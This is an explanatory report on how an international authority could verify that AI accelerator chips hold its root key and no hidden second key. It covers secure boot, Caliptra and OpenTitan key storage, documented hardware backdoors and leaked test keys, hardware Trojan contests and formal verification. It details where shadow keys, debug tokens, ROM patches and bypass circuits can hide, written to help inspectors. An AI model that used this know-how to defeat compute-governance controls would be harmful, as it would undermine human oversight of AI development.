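# Verifying that AI chips were made with an international authority's root key and no hidden second key

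## The claim to be checked and who might falsify it

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic behind large AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors are the best-known examples. An accelerator can do nothing useful until it loads firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip and controls its memory, clocks and computing units. Modern accelerators check who issued the firmware before running it, and some proposals for governing AI build on this check. Under these proposals, an accelerator would not work, or would not run the largest jobs, unless an international oversight body ("the authority") had approved its firmware or issued the chip a licence. The approval would be a digital signature, which the chip would check against a key built into its silicon during manufacture.

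Such a scheme works only if the finished chip contains the authority's root key and no other key whose owner could approve code that the authority has never seen. A buyer or a rival government cannot check this by looking at the chip, and the companies that could tell them are among those under suspicion.

### How a chip decides what to run

Digital signatures use a pair of numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that the holder publishes. The holder uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that message and was made with that private key. No existing computer can work out the private key from a well-chosen public key, so a million chips can safely contain the same public key. A chip owner who extracted it could check approvals but not forge them.

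A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, called the file's hash. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash. With a sound function, nobody can in practice construct two files that share a hash, so signers sign the hash instead of the whole file. If H(m) is the hash of a piece of firmware m, sk is the private key and pk is the public key, the signer computes s = Sign(sk, H(m)). The chip then computes Verify(pk, H(m), s), which returns true or false.

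When an accelerator powers on, its large computing units stay idle while a small separate block, the root of trust, starts first. It runs the boot ROM, a short program built into the accelerator's wiring that nobody can change after manufacture. The boot ROM copies the first piece of firmware from a memory chip on the circuit board, along with a public key and a signature. It hashes the public key and compares the result with a hash stored inside the accelerator, often in fuses, which are memory cells that the factory can write only once. If the two match, the boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the firmware. If that check also passes, the firmware runs and checks the next piece in the same way, and so on until the computing units start. If any check fails, the accelerator stops.

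Engineers call this process secure boot. The key at the bottom of the chain, or its hash, is the root key. Nothing authenticates it; the chip only compares against it. Whoever holds the matching private key therefore decides what the chip will run. In an ordinary commercial accelerator, that is the chipmaker.

The designer could give the authority a say by adding a second root key and having the boot ROM require both signatures. Licences also rely on signature checks. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes offline licensing, in which a chip checks a signed authorisation without a network connection. The authorisation carries a computing budget and an expiry date. The program that checks the licence is usually firmware, so if the chipmaker alone signs firmware, it can issue a version that skips the check, and the chip will run it. The authority therefore has to sign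 the firmware as well, or needs a licence check that is built into the circuitry.

### Why an international body would hold a signing key

The case for a shared key starts from the problem that each state would hold back on dangerous AI development only if it could be sure its rivals were doing the same, while open inspection of data centres would give away secrets. A neutral inspector would help, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider it extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would accept. They propose building the neutral party into the hardware. Their design, flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. Its firmware can enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing used for one model, or a requirement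 that several states approve a large training run.

The design leaves adjustable who writes the rules, from the chip's owner up to "a quorum of states". The guarantee processor could also require a new firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrives. The signers can change the rules for every chip in the scheme, and with this requirement they could also stop every chip by declining to sign.

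*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, describes a more compact design by Petrie. He would spread thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip, each of which checks licences against public keys in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the chip's printed pattern. Each switch needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would use less than one per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

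No such arrangement is in force. Ansari places international proposals of this type "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and rates on-chip metering of computation, which includes both designs, as still needing research and development. One estimate in the survey is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to do the work, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. Most of the difficulty is in meeting a condition that they state in one sentence of their overview, that all the relevant parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors was secured and monitored.

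### Three claims in one

A chipmaker that sells such an accelerator is really asserting three things:

1. Presence: the authority's root key is in the chip.
2. Enforcement: the chip refuses firmware or licences that lack a valid signature from the authority.
3. Exclusivity: the chip accepts nothing else.

Strictly speaking, full enforcement would include exclusivity, since a chip with a second way in can't restrict anyone who knows about it. Separating the claims is still useful because each needs different evidence.

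One good reading of the hash in a chip is enough to check that the authority's root key is present. The inspector compares that hash with the hash of the authority's public key. The inspector has to get the public key directly from the authority, because a chipmaker that had planted its own key could present the matching public key as the authority's.

A laboratory can check enforcement with a laborious but finite set of trials. It can offer the chip unsigned firmware, firmware signed with the wrong key, firmware altered by one bit after signing, and an expired licence. The chip should refuse all of them. The laboratory should also confirm that a refusal keeps the computing units off, rather than just setting a warning that other firmware can ignore.

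Exclusivity, the claim that the chip has no hidden second key, is the hard part to verify because it requires proof that something is absent. A chip might also unlock when it receives a secret 128-bit number on one of its inputs. A laboratory that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe, and it would first have to guess which input to use. A million refusals in a row would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether such a number exists.

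That leaves the circuit itself, which is finite but very large, and a hidden key could take up very little of it. By Ansari's figures, a hidden second checker the size of one of Petrie's blocks would occupy about one part in two million of an H100. A shadow key, meaning any undisclosed key, token or circuit that lets an outsider authorise code or unlock the chip, could be smaller still if it used the genuine checker. Finding a shadow key would disprove the claim, but a search that finds none is only as convincing as it was thorough, and it covers only the chip inspected, since the next one off the line may have different fuse settings.

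### Who makes the chip, and who might cheat

Several firms handle an accelerator before it first starts up, and each has its own opportunities to falsify the claim. The same firm may fill more than one role. For example, a large foundry may make its own masks and do some of its own packaging.

| Stage | What it contributes | What a cheat there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Designer (the chipmaker) | The circuits, the boot ROM and the choice of root keys | Design in a second key from the start |
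| Supplier of bought-in circuit blocks | Ready-made parts, such as memory controllers, that the designer drops in | Hide an extra function in a block that the designer never examines closely |
| Mask maker | The mask set, the plates that print each layer of the chip | Alter a plate, and with it every chip that the plate prints |
| Foundry | The printed silicon wafers | Swap a mask or change a process step, perhaps for a few wafers only |
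| Packaging and test house | Cutting, testing and assembly, and often provisioning, the writing of keys and identities into the fuses | Write a different or an additional key, or leave a test function open |
| Board assembler | The circuit board, with its power supply and firmware storage | Load other firmware or add a component, though it cannot rewrite a root key that the chip already holds |

The chipmaker has the widest access and could misuse it without malicious intent. Engineers like to have a way into a faulty chip, and an undeclared debugging shortcut is a hidden second key whatever its purpose. The chipmaker also has a financial motive, since some customers would pay more for an accelerator that doesn't enforce the rules.

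A state that pressures the chipmaker, or a foundry in its territory, is a more serious opponent. It can compel the company to cooperate and forbid it to disclose this. A hidden second key could let the state run its own accelerators without the limits that bind everyone else, and switch off other people's.

An insider works without the employer's knowledge and usually has access to only one stage of production. Some insiders do not need to touch the chips. Organisations keep signing keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign on request without releasing the private key. Someone with access to a module could get it to sign a rogue file. The signature would be genuine, and inspecting the silicon would not reveal the misuse.

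The list should also include the authority's own members. A member state that helped to set up the authority's signing equipment might keep a copy of the private key, or a majority might sign firmware that cripples a minority's chips. In either case the scheme would fail even though all three claims about the chip were true, so the people who hold the private key have to be checked as well as the chip. Requiring signatures from several parties makes this abuse harder, but it lets any one of them block an update.

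### Suspicion in both directions

So far the worry has mostly been that an owner, or a friend of the owner, could unlock a chip that the authority is supposed to control. Buyers worry instead that somebody else could shut down or spy on a chip they have paid for. Both worries are about whether anyone besides the authority holds a key, and the second has already caused a diplomatic dispute.

The H20 is a less powerful accelerator that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules for China. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that about two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks". The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts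 had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. These points show that some people wanted such functions and others thought them possible, but neither is evidence that the H20 contains a circuit for them.

The regulator nevertheless put the burden of proof on Nvidia. Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for an explanation and "relevant proof materials". *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, from the German technology site heise, took this as a demand that the company prove it uses no backdoors. It is hard to see which documents could have proved that. A design file shows what the designer intended, but a sceptic could still doubt that the chip in the box matches it.

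Nvidia denied the allegations, first in a statement to the Associated Press and then at length in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post contains no design detail or test result that an outsider could check. It argues that hardware controls create a single point of failure that hostile actors will target, an objection that also applies to the authority's key. It cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent. America's National Security Agency promoted this encryption chip, which had a built-in route for government access, in 1993. Researchers found basic flaws in it, and the existence of the access route undermined users' confidence.

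Part of this argument doesn't apply to an openly declared key. Much of the post is about secret backdoors and switches that work without the user's knowledge, while the flexHEG proposal calls for a fully open-source design that all parties can audit. The point about a single failure still applies, because if the authority's private key leaked, every chip that relied on it alone would be exposed at once, even if it was made honestly. Requiring a quorum of signers would reduce that risk but not remove it.

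Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that, despite the denial, Chinese authorities had by 12 August sent notices discouraging firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work.

The American proposal that the regulator had in mind is now close to becoming law. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling, but it stalled for months. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers apparently disagreed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah,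 of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

By July 2026 the Act was one of three China-related bills due to go into the annual defence bill, and the Chinese embassy objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Politico (cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to enter the defence package, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress still had to pass the package, and it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

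The Chip Security Act would not require chips to carry an authority's key. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that Nvidia, without waiting for the law, said at the start of December that it would make certain overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are, using monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence.

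Software that a customer knowingly installs differs from a hidden circuit, and these events do not show that the H20 had one. But they give Chinese buyers more reason than they had in July 2025 to ask about hidden circuits, and Nvidia still has no accepted way to answer.

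## Where a chip keeps its root keys, and where an undisclosed one can hide

To check that a chip accepts only the declared keys, an inspector first has to know which parts of the chip can hold a key and which could let someone do without one. Chipmakers can put a root key in either of two places, and their choice determines how much an inspector learns from opening a single chip.

### Wired in or written in

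A chipmaker can make the root key part of the chip's printed pattern, either in the contents of the boot ROM or as fixed connections in the circuit that does the comparison. Every chip from one mask set has the same key, so an inspector who reads it in one chip knows what is in the others, unless the foundry swapped a mask partway through. But if somebody steals the private key, the chipmaker has to pay for at least one new mask, and the chips already sold keep the old key permanently. Petrie's off-switches would work this way, with their public keys in mask ROM.

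The alternative is to write the key into fuses after the foundry has printed the wafer. Each chip can then hold a different value, so opening one chip reveals only what that chip contains. OpenTitan, an open-source project that publishes complete designs for root-of-trust chips, now has its Earl Grey chip take its keys from one-time programmable memory. *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that this lets the manufacturer give each product version its own keys, replace keys over time, and let a large customer take over the manufacturer's role. The last option would worry an authority, because a version with the customer's key in place of the authority's would be made with the same masks and differ only in its fuse bits.

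The wired circuits determine which fuses the boot ROM reads and what it does if they are blank, so an inspector needs both the fuse values and the circuits that interpret them.

### Why chips usually store a hash

Root keys have grown, and an ML-DSA-87 public key, which is designed to resist quantum computers, takes up 2,592 bytes. Its SHA-384 hash takes up 48 bytes, so a chipmaker that stores the hash instead has to provide and protect 54 times less permanent memory. Designers who choose signature schemes with short public keys can store the keys themselves. Earl Grey stores four elliptic-curve keys at 68 bytes each and four quantum-resistant SLH-DSA keys at 40 bytes each. With a 32-byte hash that protects the whole block against corruption, they fill 464 bytes.

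Anyone can safely read a root key or its hash, as long as nobody can change it. A chipmaker therefore has no security reason to stop inspectors from reading the fuses that store it.

Many chips also store a random secret from which they derive their individual identity, possibly in fuses next to those for the root key. Anyone who copies this secret can impersonate the chip. A chipmaker could therefore fairly object to a laboratory reading every fuse in a working chip, so the authority would have to agree in advance which fuses it needs to read.

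### Caliptra: one hash for a whole list of keys

Caliptra is an open-source root-of-trust block, about a quarter of a square millimetre in area, that chipmakers can build into processors and accelerators. Under the specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2024), the consortium that maintains Caliptra, its firmware is signed by both the vendor (the chipmaker) and the owner, such as a cloud company. The factory writes a 384-bit hash of the vendor key into fuses.

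Those 384 bits cover a list of keys. The firmware arrives with a list, D, that contains up to four hashes of elliptic-curve keys and either four hashes of ML-DSA keys or 32 of keys for another quantum-resistant scheme, LMS. It also carries the public keys that the signer has actually used. Call the fuse value F, the key in use pkᵢ, and the revocation bit for that key Rᵢ. The boot ROM, as CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes it, accepts the key only if all three of these hold:

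- H(D) = F, so the list is the one that the factory committed to;
- H(pkᵢ) = Dᵢ, so the key is on the list;
- Rᵢ = 0, so nobody has revoked the key.

The ROM then checks the signatures, requiring one elliptic-curve signature and one quantum-resistant signature each from the vendor and the owner.

This arrangement helps an inspector because nobody can in practice construct a second list with the same hash, so the 48 bytes in the fuses commit the chipmaker to one complete list of vendor keys. An inspector who has the fuse value and the list can count every key that this part of the chip will accept. The list does not show who holds each private key, so the chipmaker would have to account for every entry.

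Adding the authority's key to the chipmaker's list, however, would not make the authority's approval compulsory. The chip accepts firmware signed with any one unrevoked key of each type, so the chipmaker could keep approving its own firmware with its own keys. To prevent this, the authority would have to take over one of the two key types, or the designers would have to add a third.

The owner's role looks like the natural one, but somebody writes its key hash into a fuse field after the chip has left the factory. If that field is still zero, the ROM accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware. A chip also does not stop on a vendor hash mismatch if its life-cycle state is "unprovisioned", meaning that the factory has not yet written its fuses. An inspector therefore has to read the life-cycle bits as well as the key hash.

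### OpenTitan: separate slots for use, testing and repair

Each key in Earl Grey has a type, which determines the life-cycle states in which the chip will accept it. KEY0, the first slot of each kind, holds a key for chips in factory testing or returned for repair. KEY1 to KEY3 hold the keys for normal operation. One of the types for normal operation also permits debugging of the boot code.

Every finished chip therefore contains a disclosed test key by design. The key is harmless while the chip stays in its production state. If somebody moves the chip into the repair state, the holder of KEY0's private half can decide what the chip runs. An inspector who found all the declared keys in place would still need to find out who holds that private half and who can order the change to the repair state.

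OpenTitan has the factory lock the memory that holds the keys, because an attacker who could write extra bits into a stored key might find a pattern that weakened it and still passed the integrity check. A neighbouring area, which records whether each slot is blank, in use or revoked, stays unlocked so that owners can revoke keys later. The design relies on the next stage of firmware to lock malicious code out of this area.

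Earl Grey also has a second set of keys, which belong to the chip's owner, who can replace them. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* requires the current owner to sign a command that unlocks the chip, after which either that owner or the manufacturer endorses the next owner's keys. The manufacturer cannot unlock a chip that an owner has locked. But the manufacturer signs ROM_EXT, the firmware that enforces this rule, so it could sign a version that doesn't enforce it. An authority that held only an owner key would depend on the manufacturer not doing so. OpenTitan also allows a fixed owner, with transfers disabled, which would stop a customer from reselling the chip with new keys but would not stop the manufacturer from signing such firmware.

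### What is public about Nvidia's and AMD's chips

Much less is public about the accelerators that a treaty would cover. Nvidia and AMD both contributed to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance lists AMD's server chips and Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips among the products committed to using it, but no Nvidia product. Nvidia and AMD already let customers burn a hash of their own public key into fuses in some products. Nvidia's developer guide for its small Jetson computers has instructions for doing this, and AMD's Platform Secure Boot lets a computer maker do it to a server processor, which then starts only with that maker's firmware.

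None of this would show an inspector what is in an H100. Even a chipmaker that adopted all of Caliptra would leave important parts unpublished, because the specification excludes the physical design, integration at the foundry, and testing and set-up after manufacture. Most of the hiding places described below are in those parts.

### Extra keys, test keys and debug tokens

Nearly everything an inspector has to look for has a legitimate counterpart in the open designs, so the inspector is looking for an undeclared copy of something that chips commonly have.

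The simplest example of a hiding place is an extra key slot. Philippe Teuwen, of the French security company Quarkslab, found the equivalent in the FM11RF08S, a contactless card used for hotel doors and similar locks. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released the card in 2020, having hardened it against every known attack that used the card alone. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, describes sending the card every possible command value. Only two should have started an authentication, but sixteen did, and half of those required a key other than the two the user had set.

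Teuwen guessed that this third key might be the same throughout the card, so he tried an attack on reused keys and recovered it in about two minutes. The key opened every sample he could test. Anyone who had it could read a card's data whatever the access settings and recover all the user's own keys within minutes. Older Fudan cards had a similar backdoor with a different key, which also opened some old cards from the European firms NXP and Infineon. In an update that September, Quarkslab (2024) reported a third backdoor key, specific to another Fudan card.

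The break was fast in large part because the card's cipher was weak and decades old. If the card had used modern signatures, Teuwen would have learned that another key existed but could not have used it, though an inspector only needs to know that the key exists.

A second thing to look for is a test key that still works in the finished product. The best-documented case, PKfail, involves the Platform Key, the master key for Secure Boot on a PC. Each manufacturer should generate its own, but Binarly (2024), a firmware security company, found hundreds of devices with test keys that American Megatrends International (AMI) had generated, probably as examples for device makers to replace. One key's name included the words "DO NOT TRUST". The researchers found the problem while adding a Secure Boot feature to their scanner (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025, *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in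 Firmware Key Management*). The private half of one test key had leaked, and Binarly (2025, slides) traced the leak to a code repository that appeared on GitHub in January 2023.

Candid.Technology reports that more than a tenth of the firmware images in Binarly's collection had an untrusted key. Of the 10,095 images that members of the public uploaded, 791 had one, according to Binarly's slides (2024). Nobody had to open a chip to see these keys, because the Platform Key sits in rewritable memory and in the firmware files that manufacturers publish. The fault could also be repaired because that memory is rewritable, whereas a test key in fuses would have been permanent. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates security warnings, could point owners to updates and to a tool that replaces the key.

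Third, the inspector must look for a debug-unlock token, a secret that opens a chip's test functions. Caliptra has a declared one for use in the factory. The fuses hold the secret's hash, and the ROM compares it with the hash of whatever the tester submits. For finished chips, Caliptra uses signatures instead. It allows up to eight levels of debug access, each with its own public-key hash, and the chip issues a fresh random challenge for the debugger to sign. These hashes are separate from the vendor key hash, so an inspector who read only the vendor's would miss up to eight more sets of keys. Someone holding one of the matching private keys could gain deep access to the chip without appearing on the list of firmware signers.

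A dispute over such a function broke out in 2012, when Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. They had examined the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip from Actel, which Microsemi had since bought. They found undocumented commands on its test port, some of them protected by a secret key, and extracted the key by analysing the chip's electrical emissions. They argued that an attacker with this key could read out a customer's design or alter it.

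Microsemi replied that the chip had no feature designed to bypass the customer's security. It said the function was an internal test facility, which it disabled in all shipped chips and which could be opened on a customer-programmed chip only with the customer's passcode. Other engineers thought a leftover debugging feature was far likelier than sabotage. Both sides agreed that there was a privileged test facility behind a secret key, but disagreed about its purpose and who could reach it. An accelerator with an undeclared facility that could bypass the signature check would fail a treaty inspection under either explanation.

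### Ways around the check

The remaining hiding places in the silicon may involve no additional key. One is a patch to the ROM. Nobody can alter a printed ROM, so designers often include a way for fuses or signed updates to override parts of it. Caliptra allows patches held in fuses and requires the chip to record them before its firmware starts. If a patch replaced the step that compares hashes, an inspector who checked only the printed ROM against the published code would miss the change.

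AMD's processors had a serious flaw in their patch mechanism. They carry out complex instructions by following built-in microcode, which AMD can amend with signed patches. Each patch includes its own public key, and the processor hashes that key and compares the result with a value stored in the silicon, much as in secure boot. But AMD used the wrong kind of function for the hash. According to the Google write-up quoted on an Openwall mailing list (2025), it was CMAC, which is meant for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret. Anyone who knows the secret can construct different inputs that produce the same result.

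Openwall's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) quotes Google's finding that the supposedly secret value in an old Zen 1 processor was the worked example in a US government standard, and that AMD reused it until at least Zen 4. Google's team could therefore create its own key with the hash the processor expected, and sign patches that the processor accepted. To do this, an attacker would first need high privileges on the machine.

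spq (2025), in *EntrySign*, a talk by a Google security engineer, puts the discovery down to reverse engineering the way processors verify patches. An inspector who had merely read the stored value would have found AMD's genuine one and passed the chip. The presence of the right hash shows nothing unless the function that computes it is sound.

A circuit that ignores the check is harder to find than a patch. The check runs and fails, but the chip carries on anyway, perhaps only when a particular signal arrives. None of the cases in this section is of this kind, but Caliptra's documents show where such a circuit might sit. The surrounding chip supplies Caliptra's life-cycle state and copies the key hash from the fuses into the registers that Caliptra reads. A dishonest chipmaker could leave Caliptra untouched, with the right hash in the fuses, and supply it with a different value at start-up.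 For chips that seek a particular American security certificate, CHIPS Alliance requires a fixed circuit to do the copying, which at least gives the inspector something definite to examine.

The published code also includes a hazard, a variant called Fake ROM that developers use to save time in simulation because it skips the firmware check by default. In production mode, Fake ROM works only if someone has set an enabling bit. Checking that the factory printed the normal version would be a basic test.

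A second processor with its own root key is easy to overlook because the first may contain no hidden key. In "passive" mode, Caliptra authenticates its own firmware, but a separate ROM in the host chip starts alongside it. That ROM can load the rest of the system under whatever rules its designers chose, and Caliptra records what it loaded but does not stop it. Even perfect evidence about Caliptra's keys would then show little about who controls the accelerator.

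Server boards have the same problem on a larger scale, since a small management computer on the board starts separately from the main processor. On some Supermicro servers, Matrosov and Pagani found that this computer's first firmware was signed with a key labelled "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST", which suggested that the test key was in its permanent memory. Supermicro rejected the finding, saying that the key had not leaked and that it controlled access to the test key as strictly as to a production key. Matrosov and Pagani accepted the first point but not the second. Several months later they found the test key still in use in the latest firmware.

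Finally, fuses may still be writable after inspection, and some have to be. Caliptra's revocation bits, owner hash and version counters all change in the field. The specification calls for these writes to be authorised but lets the chipmaker decide how. A revocation bit can retire a key but not add one, so the danger is mainly sabotage. A blank key slot that anyone could fill later would be much worse. An inspector should classify every key-related fuse as locked or open, and find out who can write to each open one.

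### The right key in the wrong hands

The remaining danger, a copied private key, lies outside the chip. This has happened with Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware against a hash fused into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani list three leaks of the matching private keys. A GitHub repository exposed five keys in October 2022. Criminals who had broken into the PC maker MSI released four more in April 2023, affecting 116 devices. In 2025, two turned up in a firmware update for computers made by Clevo, and the researchers found firmware for Gigabyte machines that relied on them.

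Manufacturers could not easily replace the fused hashes, and firmware signed with leaked keys was still coming out in 2025. Each of these leaks became known because someone published the keys, by accident or for extortion. A government that had secretly copied a key would have no reason to publish it.

### How the known cases came to light

The dates below run from the first product known to be affected to public disclosure.

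| Case | First affected product | Disclosure | Approximate gap | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan FM11RF08S card | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years | Trying undocumented commands |
| Older cards with a shared backdoor key | 1998 (NXP), 2007 or earlier (Fudan) | 2024 | up to 26 years | Trying the same commands on old cards |
| PKfail | 2012 | 2024 | 12 years | Noticing the name of a key in firmware |
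| ProASIC3 (disputed) | 2005 | 2012 | 7 years | Scanning the test port and measuring emissions |
| AMD microcode | 2017 | 2025 | 8 years | Reverse engineering the signature check |

Trying undocumented commands worked on the Fudan card because the card responded with a random number before anyone had supplied the right key. A chip that responded only after receiving the whole secret would have looked normal. The method is still worth using in any inspection, since it takes little effort and an engineer's forgotten shortcut is unlikely to be hidden that well.

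Universal keys were also easier to find than selective ones would have been. Teuwen could confirm his result on any card, and Binarly could see the same few test keys across manufacturers. If Fudan had put its key into one card in a thousand, a researcher with a small set of samples would probably have missed it. Sampling can expose a wired-in shadow key because every chip made from the same masks has it, but it would probably miss a key in the fuses of a few chips.

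PKfail lasted the longest of the cases that needed no special equipment. The keys were readable for twelve years, and at least one was labelled as untrustworthy, but probably few people compared the keys in shipped products with a list of the ones that should be there. Matrosov and Pagani found that this comparison gets harder as the number of keys grows. They counted 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2024, and six in Acer's. The share of affected devices dropped sharply after the disclosure, and by May 2025 Binarly had found none among that year's releases. An authority could insist on a short list of permitted keys from the start and check every chip model against it.

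That comparison would not have caught the AMD flaw, because the stored value was correct. The people who found the flaw had to work out the processor's whole decision procedure from a commercial product, without AMD's drawings. A treaty inspector could demand those drawings.

These are also only the failures that somebody noticed, and in most of them the designers seem to have been careless or to have wanted a convenient way in. Someone trying to deceive an international inspectorate would avoid readable labels, responses to unknown commands and keys shared by every chip.

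## Checking the design before manufacture

Comparing a finished chip with the chipmaker's drawings can't expose a hidden second key that the chipmaker put in the drawings. Even if an inspector imaged every layer and found an exact match, that would show only that the foundry had printed the key correctly. Much research on hardware security assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory, but an authority can't assume that, because the chipmaker is one of the suspects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that when the designer is under suspicion, somebody must also check that the design contains no backdoor. Reviewers can do this before anyone makes a mask, while a correction is still cheap.

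### From source code to masks

Engineers first describe a chip's logic in source code, which specifies what each part of the circuit does in each clock cycle. A synthesis program converts this code into a gate list, which names every logic gate and the wires between them. Another program arranges the gates on the silicon, adds power lines and clock wiring, and routes the connections. The mask maker uses the resulting layout to make the masks.

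The source code is the version of the design that people can most easily understand, so a search for shadow keys should start there. The chipmaker would have to disclose at least the source code for the root of trust. Anyone can read the source code of the Caliptra and OpenTitan roots of trust, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone has examined all of it. When the security firm NCC Group (2023) audited Caliptra's firmware, its staff consulted the hardware source code to understand the firmware, but the hardware, where no update can remove a fault, was not formally in scope.

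Reviewers could confirm that the layout comes from the approved source by running the same programs themselves and comparing the results. This is practical for the boot ROM's software if everyone uses the same compiler and settings, but much harder for the layout. Baker and colleagues note that design programs may give a different result on each run, and that a modern project can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, who released software from a layout contest with their 2025 paper *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, warn that results also vary between versions of the same commercial layout program.

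An equivalence checker takes two versions of a circuit and searches for any input that would make them behave differently, regardless of where their gates are placed. A reviewer can use it to compare the source with the gate list, then extract a second gate list from the layout and compare that too. But if the source contains a hidden second key, a gate list with the same key will pass. The checker also compares only logic, so it can overlook an analogue addition, such as a capacitor that slowly charges until it trips a switch. The reviewer would have to account separately for every shape in the layout that doesn't correspond to anything in the gate list.

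Once the reviewers are satisfied, the authority can publish a hash of the approved layout file. The mask maker can then confirm that it has received the right file, without the hash revealing the design to the public. The hash has to cover the final version, because foundries sometimes merge their own memory cells into a layout after the designer has handed it over, and mask makers adjust the shapes to compensate for optical distortion. If the authority approved only the file from before these steps, somebody could hide a change among the legitimate ones.

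### Can a layout be too full to alter?

Approval would give more assurance if nobody could fit anything extra into the approved layout. Knechtel and colleagues tested this in their contest. Four competing "blue" teams, with 23 designers in all, tried to protect the layouts of six encryption circuits against a "red" team of three acting as a dishonest foundry. The red team devised 36 hardware Trojans that leaked secrets, corrupted results or wasted power. Everyone used commercial design software and an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process.

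The blue teams shrank the circuits, moved gates closer together and added wiring detours to use up spare room. In the densest layout, gates filled almost 95 per cent of the available sites. The rules barred filler cells, which have no function and which an attacker could delete. No team used up all the free space. The red team's most aggressive method, which also removed surplus parts of the original circuit, inserted every Trojan into every protected layout.

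The attack was harder than this suggests, because most of the altered layouts broke manufacturing or timing rules. Pairing the 36 Trojans with the best three teams' layouts gave 108 combinations. During the contest, the red team completed only one of these without violations. With better techniques afterwards, it completed 18 of the 108, nine of them in the winning team's layouts, and each attempt took only tens of minutes. A real attacker could also repair violations by hand.

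An equivalence check on the final file would expose such Trojans, because they add logic that isn't in the approved gate list. But a foundry could still add one after that check, so even if the layout is crowded, the authority still needs to compare finished chips with the approved layout.

### The rule to be proved

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* states the basic requirement that the ROM verify the signature on the next stage of firmware before executing it. The authority needs a broader rule that all code, however it is started, must pass a signature check against one of the declared keys before it runs. On a chip that follows this rule, unapproved code could run only if somebody misused a private key or broke the cryptography.

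Let K be the set of declared keys. For every piece of code m and every time t, the rule is:

Runs(m, t) ⇒ ∃ k ∈ K, ∃ s, ∃ t′ < t such that Verify(k, H(m), s) = true at time t′

The arrow means "implies" and ∃ means "there is". The code m must be the code in memory at the moment it runs, or an attacker could have approved code checked and then replace it before it runs. If K includes the chipmaker's keys, a chip that lets the chipmaker approve firmware alone satisfies the rule. To give the authority a veto, K must contain only the authority's keys, and any requirement for the chipmaker's signature must be a separate rule.

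Formal verification can prove mathematically that such a rule holds. *Formally Verifying the Correctness and Safety of OpenTitan Boot Code using CBMC* (Søndergaard and Jensen, 2021) explains how the tool CBMC does this for programs. CBMC converts the program into a set of equations, C, and the rule into another, P. It then looks for a solution to "C and not P", which would be a run of the program that breaks the rule. If no solution exists, the rule holds within the limits of the search.

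Analyzing the circuit's equations with a solver is far more powerful than testing against a shadow key. Laboratory testers cannot realistically guess a secret 128-bit number, but a solver can find it from the equations. If the circuit stores only the secret's hash, the solver cannot recover the secret. The reviewer can instead replace the hash function with one that may return any value, and the solver will then find the hidden route as a way to run code without a signature check.

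### What formal verification has covered so far

Søndergaard and Jensen, students at Aalborg University in Denmark, worked with a second student group to write their own version of OpenTitan's boot code from the project's documentation, because the original was unfinished. They proved all 11 of their security properties for it, which fully met one of their four security goals and partly met the other three. They modelled the surrounding hardware but did not verify it. In their simulated attacks on that hardware, tampering with the flash memory, the ROM or the cryptographic accelerator could make the chip crash or run malicious code.

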